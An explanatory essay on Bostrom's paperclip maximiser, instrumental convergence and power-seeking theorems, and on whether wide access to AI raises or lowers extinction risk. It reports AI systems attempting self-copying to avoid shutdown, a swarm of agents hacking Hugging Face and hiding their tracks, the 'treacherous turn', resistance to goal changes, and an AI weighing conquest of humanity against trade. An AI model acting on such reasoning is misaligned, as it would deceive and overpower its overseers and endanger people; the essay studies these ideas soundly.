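# The paperclip maximiser and whether widespread access to AI raises or lowers the risk of extinction

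## The question and the terms it depends on

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about how an artificial intelligence could destroy humanity without malice. In it, a machine far more intelligent than any human has one goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. It gets rid of humans because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful atoms.

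The story bears on a dispute over who should have access to advanced AI. One side fears a world with one powerful AI, because nothing else would be strong enough to check it. The other fears a world with thousands, because any one of them could slip out of control or serve somebody with murderous aims. The story can support both fears. Readers who focus on the machine's lack of rivals will want rivals to exist, while those who focus on how a single badly chosen goal is enough to kill everyone will want very few people to be able to choose an AI's goal.

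The dispute is older than today's AI systems. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quoted an interview about the newly founded laboratory OpenAI, in which Elon Musk asked "do you want many AIs, or a small number of AIs?" and answered that many was probably good. Sam Altman, his co-founder, wanted AI to be freely available to everyone and expected OpenAI's work to be open source even if it surpassed human intelligence. OpenAI has since moved far from that position. It released some downloadable models in 2025 but keeps its best systems on its own servers, as NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* recounts.

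In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) thought both extremes of access to AI looked really bad. At one extreme, a single company that built the most advanced AI would also determine its values. At the other, the company would release all the code, so anyone with enough computing power could run the system, and shutting it down would be difficult. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, favoured widespread access in Meta's August 2026 letter, *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that people's values conflict, so any single superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field) would have to favour some people over others.

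### Models, weights, agents and misalignment

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. How it does this depends on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that a computer, not a programmer, adjusts during training. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that training a large model from scratch is expensive and difficult, while fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, takes far less computing power. The weights can be stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and adequate hardware can run the model.

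An AI agent is a model connected through software to tools that let it browse the internet, run code and operate other systems over many steps. Agents are attractive because nobody has to supervise each step, but this also means that mistakes can compound before a human intervenes, as Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* observes.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. A misaligned system need not be malicious, conscious or incompetent; the paperclip maximiser is extremely good at making paperclips. Laboratory research has given the idea some support. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, a Wall Street Journal explainer of September 2026, reports that models have learned power-seeking behaviour and have taken steps to avoid shutdown, such as attempting to copy themselves to another server. These results come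 from tests, and a system that tries to copy itself is still a long way from one that could overpower humanity.

"Alignment" can mean alignment with an AI's user or with its developer, and the difference matters for the argument about access. Zuckerberg wants agents that share their user's goals, and says most laboratories instead enforce a central set of values. An agent that helps a poisoner is aligned with its user but not with its developer, so solving alignment in Zuckerberg's sense would leave open what to do about dangerous users.

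### What "widespread access" can mean

Writers on both sides use the word "access" whether many people can use a model, many people hold a copy of one, or many organisations can build one.

Most people use AI through hosted access, where the model stays on its developer's servers and users send it requests over the internet, as with Anthropic's Claude. The operator can watch how people use the model, restrict them, raise the price or withdraw the service, as Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* notes. For example, in June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to US citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The government later lifted the restrictions, Calcalist reported.

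A model has open weights when its developer publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training, for anyone to download, run and modify. Meta did this in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model of 30 billion parameters. *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power* (Sunnetci, 2026) reports that the model runs on a home computer with one consumer graphics processor and can carry out multi-step tasks without an internet connection. Larger open models need specialised hardware. Whatever the model's size, the developer no longer controls who has it or what they do to it, and a user with the necessary skill can remove its safety features.

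Having a model's weights is not enough to build the next model. Griffin and Wagner, in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*, note that users of Muse Glimmer do not get everything used to make it. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, therefore reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Zuckerberg's letter still calls such models "open source", so in public debate the phrase usually means open weights.

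Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is a much rarer ability. OpenAI, which made the model Astra, has it. A non-commercial public consortium in Switzerland has trained a national model on public supercomputers and released everything, but that model is not at the frontier. Some organisations that can train very strong models give them away. In Mozilla's ranking of 1 September 2026, the top four models were closed and the next four were open.

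An argument that holds for one kind of access to AI may fail for another. Zuckerberg writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. If all these lawyers were the same hosted model, however, every litigant would depend on one company, which could withdraw the service or bias the advice. The example therefore supports having several independent systems better than it supports everyone renting the same one. Zuckerberg partly addresses this problem, since he also wants several frontier laboratories whose models have different values.

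The case against wide access should not treat somebody who runs Muse Glimmer at home as another developer who might train an uncontrollable superintelligence. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. According to danielms, open models are not yet intelligent enough for this, and organisations outside the frontier lack the computing power to attempt it. danielms therefore concludes that governments should stop frontier development and need not ban open weights to do so. The writer discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models. The argument covers only current models and this one danger, so it does not address the worry that a user could strip out the safeguards and ask for help with a weapon.

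Hosted access and open weights differ most in their safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked a request to Claude for help with a research proposal on making the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*. A developer can block such requests only while the model stays on its own servers.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and recoverable harm

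Extinction means the death of every human being. An existential catastrophe is anything that permanently destroys most of what humanity could have become, and extinction is the plainest case. Bostrom was already considering the wider category in 2003, when he warned that a superintelligence might bring about a "false utopia" in which "things essential to human flourishing have been irreversibly lost". The Hindustan Times describes two such outcomes. In one, people cede decisions to machines until they can no longer direct or even understand their own future. In the other, AI systems keep humans as pets. People might all still be alive, and even comfortable, in both cases.

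Many feared disasters fall outside this class because societies could rebuild after them. One example would be cyberattacks that took down power grids or financial systems. Another is the event that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described in September 2026, in which a swarm of AI agents takes over much of the internet and causes billions of dollars in damage. A recoverable disaster could still kill millions of people, as long as it left enough of the world intact for the survivors to rebuild.

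Writers often use these terms interchangeably. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) uses "x-risk", the common abbreviation of existential risk, to mean only extinction by AI. He calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of the world's population. This calculation relies on the narrower meaning because it counts only deaths, and so would leave out a permanent dictatorship in which nobody died, however terrible it was.

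The dispute about access depends heavily on which outcome people have in mind. If wide access makes a permanent dictatorship less likely, it lowers existential risk, but it lowers the risk of extinction only if dictatorships make extinction more likely. On biological and chemical weapons, Zuckerberg says that there are few precedents from which to judge the danger, and that society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge. This is a reasonable way to handle disasters that leave survivors, but it offers no protection against a first example that kills everyone.

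### Loss of control, misuse and seizure of power

The dispute concerns three routes to catastrophe. One is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people cannot stop the systems. The paperclip maximiser is an example. Researchers have also imagined less fanciful examples, in which a misaligned system secretly spreads a biological weapon or tricks two nuclear powers into war.

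Misuse occurs when a person, group or state directs an obedient AI system towards mass harm, for instance by having it design a new virus. Some people who dismiss the danger of misaligned AI take misuse seriously. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay in Breakthrough Journal, gives little credence to claims that AI may soon act on its own motivations, but accepts that governments, criminals and other groups can do terrible damage with it. A report by the research organisation RAND, which the Los Angeles Times cites, also envisaged humans, not autonomous AI, carrying out a biological attack.

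A seizure of power is the use of AI by a few people to gain lasting control over everyone else. It resembles misuse, but the people responsible want to rule the world and have no reason to wreck it. Bostrom raised this danger alongside the paperclip example in 2003, in a passage quoted in IFLScience's *How An AI Asked To Produce Paperclips*. He wrote that the creators of a superintelligence might build it to serve only a select group of humans.

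Wider access may raise some of these dangers and lower others. It could make a seizure of power harder, since fewer people would face an AI-equipped faction without AI of their own. It could also put dangerous tools into more hands, although defenders would have them too. Loss of control is the most disputed of the three. The newsletter Platformer objected that Zuckerberg's letter redefines AI safety as a question of how power is distributed, when the pressing question is whether people can control the systems they build. The objection is partly unfair, because Zuckerberg does discuss the possibility that humanity loses control of AI. But his remedy is again a balance of power, with many agents and several laboratories' models checking one another. He and his critics disagree about whether rivalry among AI systems could make up for a failure to control each of them.

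Real events do not always fit into a single category. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face, took control of servers and tried to cover their tracks. People worried about loss of control saw this as an early, small instance of it. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports a different lesson from Philip Rathle, chief technology officer of the software company Neo4j, who said that Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier ones.

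### The public debate of September 2026

These questions reached the general press in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that his former employer and OpenAI were racing to build technologies that could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Minutes later, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly confirmed that he and his colleagues sincerely held such views. He put the risk of extinction over the next decade at more than 10%. Coxon put it at about 10%, and Amodei agreed, according to O'Connell's *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026). A year earlier, Amodei had spoken of a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". These figures are all personal judgements, and the 25% does not contradict the lower ones because an outcome can be very bad without being extinction.

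The sceptics include Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, who called the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" and said that they help the laboratories recruit. The investor David Sacks saw Anthropic's warnings as an attempt to burden smaller competitors with regulation. O'Connell wrote that he believed the extinction story no more than he had a decade earlier, when he spent months among Bostrom's circle, and that he read the paperclip maximiser as a metaphor for companies that treat human lives as raw material for profit. One contributor to MIT Technology Review saw no realistic way for AI with present-day capabilities to kill everyone, while another was more cautious.

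O'Connell, the Hindustan Times and the Los Angeles Times all retold the paperclip story that month to explain how a harmless-sounding goal could end in disaster, but none of them connected it to who should be able to download a model. Technology companies had urged Washington in an open letter in July not to restrict open weights, but most of the discussion about extinction left the subject out. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) complained on 24 September that, after a month of talk about AI safety, surprisingly few people had asked what the US government should do about open models that keep getting better.

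## The paperclip maximiser, premise by premise

### Where the example came from

On 11 March 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was writing about how to build a friendly AI, told the Extropians mailing list that the hostile machines he feared would have no admirable qualities, only "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He mentioned the paperclips in passing, without explaining them. Bostrom (2003) used the same example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which he presented at a conference in Baden-Baden that summer. The two men knew each other's work, and Bostrom probably wrote his paper months before the conference, so it is unclear who thought of the example first. In 2023 Yudkowsky offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier message that he remembered writing.

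Bostrom and Yudkowsky drew different lessons from the paperclip maximiser. In Bostrom's version, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the AI's goals. Yudkowsky has since said he meant that people give the AI some other goal, and its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to humans, according to *Paperclip maximizer*, a wiki page on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. Researchers call Bostrom's case a failure of outer alignment and Yudkowsky's a failure of inner alignment. Programmers could prevent an outer alignment failure by choosing a better goal, but even a perfect choice would not be enough to prevent an inner one.

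Neither man predicted that anyone would build a paperclip machine. *Paperclip maximizer*, an older LessWrong Wiki article, says paperclips suit the example because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, carry little emotional weight. Bostrom called his paper a "cartoonish sketch" and gave no probability for a paperclip disaster. He wanted to show that a superintelligence could have a goal that no human shares. He told Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, that people tend to imagine such machines as very clever maths nerds, a habit the example was meant to expose. He later told another interviewer that the paperclips stand for a wider category of failures, in which people ask a system for one thing and the results are good at first.

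Bostrom developed the argument more fully in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguished three ways a project to build a superintelligence could end in existential catastrophe, and the EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* summarises them. In "perverse instantiation", the AI achieves its goal in a way its programmers never intended, for example by turning its sponsor into a grinning idiot to please him. In "infrastructure profusion", it converts much of the universe into equipment for pursuing its goal, as the paperclip maximiser does. "Mind crime" is the mistreatment of computer processes that matter morally.

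### The steps of the argument

Written out as a list, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. This is the orthogonality thesis.
2. Some AI has an open-ended final goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible.
3. Whatever its final goal, an AI will usually find the same things useful, including its own survival and more resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
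4. The AI is far more capable than humans.
5. No rival is able to stop it.
6. Therefore the AI takes what humans need to live, or removes them as a threat, and humanity dies out as a side effect.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means.

### A strange goal without a limit

Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis at length in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. Someone can use that skill to cure malaria or to make paperclips, and it does not favour either goal.

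A machine that wants paperclips for their own sake has no reason to care what people do with them. It might understand that its makers only wanted tidy desks without wanting that itself. Many readers object that such a clever machine would notice how pointless paperclips are. Keith Henson raised a version of this objection with Yudkowsky (2004) in *Re: Ethics*, an email exchange on another mailing list. He suggested that if the machine started thinking about what paperclips are for, it might switch from metal to plastic, then branch out into report covers, which hold papers together better, and end up making magnetic media. The message he was answering had argued that the machine's target stays constant and only its aim improves.

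Bostrom compares this with David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. He does not think the thesis depends on Hume being right, because an agent's existing desires might be strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce. The thesis could also be true even if there are moral facts. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence.

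If the orthogonality thesis were false because great intelligence always brought benevolence, the argument would fail, since the AI would give up its goal before hurting anyone. But if great intelligence ruled out only some goals, the argument would still work as long as one dangerous goal remained possible. The thesis is only about what is possible in principle, so it doesn't establish how likely a real laboratory is to produce an AI with a strange goal. Bostrom worries about that for a separate reason. He thinks it is probably technically easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi than one with human-like values.

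The goal also has to be open-ended. Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* defines the machine's utility, the quantity it tries to make as large as possible, as the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. On this measure, the trillionth paperclip is worth as much as the first, so no number of paperclips is enough. The machine only has to prefer, of any two actions it has considered, the one it expects to lead to more paperclips; it does not have to find the best possible plan.

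Bostrom argues that an AI might gather resources without limit even if its goal is to make a fixed number of paperclips, such as 32. Suppose that the AI has made its 32 paperclips and is 99.9% sure that it counted correctly and that they all meet the specification. Another inspection might raise this to 99.99%. If the AI gets a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure, its expected utility equals its probability of success, so the inspection adds 0.0009. The next inspection would add less, but still something, and better instruments would make it more reliable. An AI that maximises expected utility keeps checking, and keeps acquiring the resources to check, as long as it gives up nothing it values by doing so and no other action would raise its expected utility more.

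The variant shows that a small target does not make an AI safe if the AI still tries to maximise its chance of hitting it. The variant's argument fails if the AI counts effort or side effects against a plan, or if it stops at "good enough". The economist Herbert Simon suggested in 1956 that an agent could "satisfice", or carry out any plan that passes some threshold. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, doubt that this would be safe, because one plan that passes the threshold is to build a second, powerful AI to do the job. Still, an AI with modest goals and a genuine aversion to side effects would leave most of the world alone. The argument that an AI would cause extinction therefore requires it to have an open-ended goal, or something with the same effect.

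### What the goal makes useful

The instrumental convergence thesis explains why a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips probably would not stay in its factory, use only the wire it was given and let the engineers turn it off at night. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. His example was a chess robot, which he said in a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

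Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading, since it suggests an urge that the AI might struggle to resist. He points out that people have no drive to file their tax returns, but most file because not filing would interfere with nearly everything they want. He lists five goals that an AI might pursue for the same kind of reason, and the paperclip goal leads to each of them.

One is self-preservation. If somebody destroys the machine, there will probably be fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to prevent this even if it places no value on its own existence. It also has a reason to copy itself, as Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), on Omohundro's website, notes for the chess player. If it can, losing one body matters little as long as another copy goes on making paperclips.

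Keeping the same goal in the copies matters more, and Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. If a programmer wanted to make the machine value human happiness instead, the machine would judge the change by its present goal and resist, because a future spent on human happiness would contain too few paperclips. Bostrom argued in his 2003 paper that, for the same reason, a superintelligence with a friendly goal would stay friendly, just as a true friend would not choose to become someone who wants to hurt you. It is therefore important to get the goal right before the machine is strong enough to protect it.

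Cognitive enhancement helps because a more intelligent machine finds better ways to make paperclips. Omohundro expected such a machine to examine its own workings carefully before changing them, since a faulty change could permanently alter its goal. He also expected it to remove inconsistencies in what it wants. If it preferred steel clips to brass ones, brass to plastic and plastic to steel, somebody could keep swapping its clips for the kind it preferred and charge it a little each time. Bostrom is more cautious, arguing that an agent that never meets anyone trying to exploit it loses little by being slightly inconsistent, and that one with reliable advisers may not need much intelligence of its own.

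Better technology turns the same metal and energy into more paperclips, so the machine has a reason to improve its factories and eventually to build spacecraft. Finally, it has a reason to acquire resources, because paperclips are made of matter and making them takes energy. Bostrom observes that even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use resources from the rest of the universe to defend that planet and to calculate how best to use the planet. Once the paperclip machine can build a self-copying probe, one launch could start the settlement of a large part of the visible universe.

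Omohundro also discusses a way the machine could turn out less dangerous than the story suggests. Its designers might measure its success with a counter and mistakenly make a high reading the goal. The machine could then raise the number without making any paperclips. It would still have a reason to stop people from resetting the counter, so it would not necessarily be safe. Omohundro thinks designers can avoid this mistake by defining the goal in terms of the world outside the machine.

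The premise describes a tendency with exceptions. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that people are intelligent but often do not behave this way, since many never try to become more rational and many reject high-powered careers. This is some evidence against a universal law, although people usually have many goals, while the paperclip maximiser has one goal without limit. If an AI lacked these instrumental goals, its strange final goal would be mostly harmless, because the AI would accept correction and use only what people gave it.

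### Ability and the absence of rivals

In the LessWrong Wiki's example, a paperclip maximiser with roughly human abilities might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them or begin to manufacture them. It would obey the law whenever breaking it was likely to get it caught. The same goal would lead to catastrophe only if the machine could overpower the people who would object.

Its ability must also be broad. Bostrom does not count the chess computer Deep Blue as a superintelligence, because it was good at only one thing. He wrote that a superintelligence would also be good at science and social skills, and might invent weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power. He thought it might persuade its makers to let it out even if they kept it on an isolated computer and exchanged only text with it.

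It is hard to say in detail how such a machine would win. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare the situation to playing against a far stronger chess program, where a player cannot predict the program's next move but can be confident of losing. The comparison is limited because chess players start with equal forces and can both see the whole board. A new AI would start with few resources of its own and depend on people for electricity, in a world where much is hidden and experiments take time. The premise therefore requires that intelligence can make up for a very poor starting position. If it cannot, humans could contain a paperclip maximiser even if it had no rivals.

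A machine far more intelligent than any person might still face other machines that are just as intelligent. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that the first superintelligence would "quite possibly" be unrivalled. He thought that AI might go from roughly human level to superintelligence in days rather than years, which would leave competitors no time to catch up. A system with a lead large enough to dominate the world has what he later called a decisive strategic advantage. If it uses this lead to become the world's single decision-making agency, the result is a singleton.

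In the 2014 book, Bostrom says that any attempt to stop an AI with such an advantage will fail. An AI that does not have one yet might hide its plans and cooperate until it does, which he calls a "treacherous turn". This makes rivals less useful, because they have to be strong enough to stop the AI and also realise that it is dangerous while they can still act.

Without the premise that the paperclip maximiser has no rivals, extinction no longer follows, though it may still happen. Other AI systems might defeat the maximiser, strike a deal with it, or start a war that kills everyone. Bostrom admits in the 2012 paper that an agent facing competitors of similar power may not find it worthwhile to keep gathering resources, for instance because others have already taken them. He adds that powerful rivals complicate the reasoning "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". The best-known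 version of the argument is therefore weakest in a multipolar world, where several systems or powers have comparable strength.

### When an agent trades and when it seizes

An AI that wants more resources can look for ones that people aren't using, trade with people for theirs, or take them. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) lists trade alongside "manipulation, theft, domination, or murder" as different means to the same end. The argument is incomplete without a reason why the AI would choose one of the violent means.

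Some writers expect powerful AI systems to coexist peacefully with humanity. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention Frank Tipler, who thinks that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Mark Waser argues that intelligent systems will become ethical because cooperation is useful for almost any goal. J. Storrs Hall appeals to comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by leaving some work to others.

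Benson-Tilsen and Soares tested these ideas in a simple mathematical model of a universe divided into regions. The agent's actions in each region can use up resources or produce new ones, and it follows whichever plan gives the highest total value. Humans live in one region, and the agent does not care what happens there. If the agent can get back whatever it uses to extract resources from that region, and those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every best plan involves extracting them. The same is true if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than anything it could lose there.

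This is a good reply to Tipler. The greater supply of energy in space does not protect the Earth, because the AI could take both. Showing that it would leave people alone requires showing that stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yields. The paper argues that this is implausible, since each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day and carries, on average, about a hundred million joules of chemical energy in living matter.

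This does not yet answer Waser and Hall, because an agent can also extract resources from a region by trading with its inhabitants. The agent in the paper cooperates only as long as cooperation brings in more than force would. The paper accepts that trade may be the easiest way to get resources from people, provided that the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Comparative advantage does not change this, because it shows only that a strong party gains more from trading with a weak one than from ignoring it. The strong party might gain still more by taking the land the weak one lives on.

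Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, likewise holds that the likelihood of aggression depends on how much an AI expects from cooperation compared with an attack that may succeed or fail. Let T be the number of paperclips the AI expects if it trades, W the number if it fights and wins, L the number if it fights and loses, and p its chance of winning. It does better by fighting when

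pW + (1 − p)L > T.

Suppose trade would bring the AI 60 trillion paperclips, victory 100 trillion and defeat none. It should attack only if its chance of winning is above 60%. Against an equal, it has an even chance, so an attack would yield 50 trillion paperclips on average, and probably less, because the war would destroy factories and metal that the winner wanted. Against humans who have a 1% chance of stopping it, an attack would yield 99 trillion on average. The AI's goal and character are the same in both cases, and only the balance of power differs.

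The example also shows why an open-ended goal matters. A machine that values every paperclip equally considers only the average result, so it will risk its existence on slightly favourable odds. An agent that was nearly satisfied with 60 trillion paperclips would need much better odds before it risked them. Shulman suggests that people could reduce the danger by building systems whose wants take few resources to satisfy, and by making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets from cooperation and what it could get from a successful attack.

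Rivals can change every term in this comparison. They can lower the AI's chance of winning and increase what it would lose even in victory, and they may have more to offer in trade than humans do. They may also deter an attack by threatening revenge. Omohundro credits Shulman with observing that an AI might add revenge to its own goals and reveal this to others, so that they believe it would strike back even if doing so greatly harmed it. This is one of the few cases in which an AI has a reason to change its final goal, and it arises only because other agents are present.

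This explains why two AI systems of equal strength might keep the peace. Humans benefit only if at least one of the systems would defend them, or if fighting over people's resources would be too damaging to the others. Otherwise the systems could trade with one another and still take from people, who would be weak compared with all of them. The model does not show which is more likely, because it has only one agent, which plans perfectly, and it treats any others as part of a world whose reactions the agent can predict.

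### The two readings in the dispute over access

Opponents of wide access can point out that the disaster in Bostrom's version comes from a goal that nobody wanted. Bostrom's 2003 paper discusses this kind of mistake separately from the danger that selfish creators build a superintelligence to serve only themselves. Kind owners of a paperclip maximiser would die with everyone else, so moving the machine from a selfish company to a charity would not save anyone. Yudkowsky's version makes the point more strongly, because the owners choose a good goal and the machine ends up with a different one.

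On this reading, the danger grows with the number of groups that can build such a machine, since each of them could make the mistake. Good intentions reduce the danger only by making people more careful or more willing to stop. A monopoly would be dangerous on this reading too, because a single well-meaning company could still make the mistake, and nobody else would have a machine strong enough to correct it.

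Supporters of wide access can point to the premise that nothing can stop the machine, since wide access might produce rivals that could. The comparison between trade and seizure gives this argument some support, because an AI that would attack a helpless world might bargain with a well-defended one. But the rivals must be nearly as strong as the AI at the time it could attack, and they must not share its goal. Thousands of people running much weaker models would not by themselves be strong enough.

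The two readings are compatible because they rely on different premises. Each additional organisation that builds a superintelligence adds another chance of a badly chosen goal, but its machine may also stop somebody else's. The thought experiment contains no numbers for weighing these two effects.

In 2003, Bostrom wanted the first superintelligence to have philanthropic values and to give at least all humans a significant share of the benefits. He did not conclude that there should be many superintelligences. He thought a philanthropic one could protect humanity from other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology. He also thought humanity would probably have to take the gamble of building a superintelligence sooner or later, and that the overall risk would be lowest if people built it "with great care, as soon as possible".

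## Whether the thought experiment describes the AI systems being built

Omohundro and Bostrom defended instrumental convergence with examples, such as the robot obsessed with chess. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a theorem about it, though philosophers still dispute how much the theorem shows. Some people who study or build language models raise a separate objection that companies are not building ideal agents with arbitrary goals, so results about such agents may not apply to the systems being built.

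### A theorem about staying switched on

Suppose an AI can either let people shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Nobody knows its goals, so we assign each of the four outcomes a random value, and each is equally likely to be the most valuable. Shutdown is the AI's best choice only when its outcome is the most valuable, so staying on is better in three cases out of four. If staying on led to 99 outcomes, it would be better in 99 cases out of 100. This holds even if the AI does not fear death or value its own existence.

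The theorem works by counting, so it does not depend on a random draw. Any four different values, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be distributed among the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of these arrangements, and one of the other outcomes gets it in the remaining 18. Turner and colleagues compare two actions where the options that follow the first include a copy of the options that follow the second. They prove that, under some conditions on how the agent can move around, at least as many arrangements favour the first action as favour the second, whatever the starting values. In this sense, "most" goals favour keeping options open.

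The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that learns from rewards. The world has a finite number of states, the agent's actions influence which state comes next, and each state carries a reward. A number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. The paper defines the power of a state s as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

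Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over possible goals, of [V(s) − R(s)].

Here V(s) is the largest total reward the agent can expect if it starts in s, and R(s) is the reward for starting in s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot choose where it starts, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a shutdown state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can move to the best of three states and stay there has a power of 3/4, which is the average of the highest of three such numbers.

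The result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Turner and colleagues illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man, without its usual scoring. At one point, moving left gets the player killed, while the other directions leave thousands of long-run futures open. Under most scoring rules, it is therefore best not to go left, even though most of those rules look nothing like the real one. The same reasoning favours some harmless behaviour. A robot crossing a room with a vase in it will tend not to smash the vase straight away, since a broken vase leaves it with fewer options.

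Turner and colleagues assume that the agent always knows which state it is in and follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that no other rule can beat. Real systems rarely come close to this, but the assumption matters less than it seems. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli extended the result to many decision procedures that someone could redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting, including any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes.

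The assumption about goals is harder to relax. The count gives every arrangement of rewards the same weight, as if a developer were equally likely to end up with any of them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good one. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. They make no claim about when any real AI might do this.

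### What follows from not knowing the goal

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also assumes that we don't know an AI's goals, but reaches a weaker conclusion. Gallow distinguishes two claims that Bostrom conflates: that resources or technology would be useful to an agent that had them, and that the agent will try to get them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. An AI may also have to give something up to get resources or technology, and whether it counts that as a loss depends on what it wants.

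Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws her desires at random, giving each way the world could turn out a value independent of the others. If Sia makes a one-off choice between two options with different expected results, she is equally likely to prefer either. For example, she is as likely to prefer leaving a stock of raw materials alone as taking it.

This is compatible with Turner's theorem, in which an agent that stays on has further choices to make. Gallow finds a similar bias when he gives Sia a series of choices. In one example, she can take the day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. With five prizes, the first would be the best in only one case out of five, so she would usually wait.

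He denies that this amounts to a drive to survive. Suppose that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she lives, she faces the same choice again. All but one of her possible plans start by playing, so if she picks a whole plan in advance and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. She favours choices that might lead to more choices, even at considerable risk to her life.

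Gallow finds some support for one item on Bostrom's list, the preservation of goals. Suppose that Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them so that she will certainly choose the first prize. Keeping her desires lets her choose the better of two possible worlds, while changing them leads to a single third world. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is best in two cases out of three.

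Sia also leans towards options whose results are more certain. An uncertain option averages over many worlds, some she likes and some she doesn't, so it is seldom the one she values most. The effect can be modest. In one example, she chooses among three options with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%. It's unclear that this makes her more dangerous, since the result of an attack on humanity could depend on how people responded. Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence contains "grains of truth" but does not make catastrophe the default outcome.

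Other philosophers question the logic of the thesis. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals. That would remove goal preservation, the item that Gallow kept. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's reasoning requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that neither leading kind of account supports the frightening conclusion.

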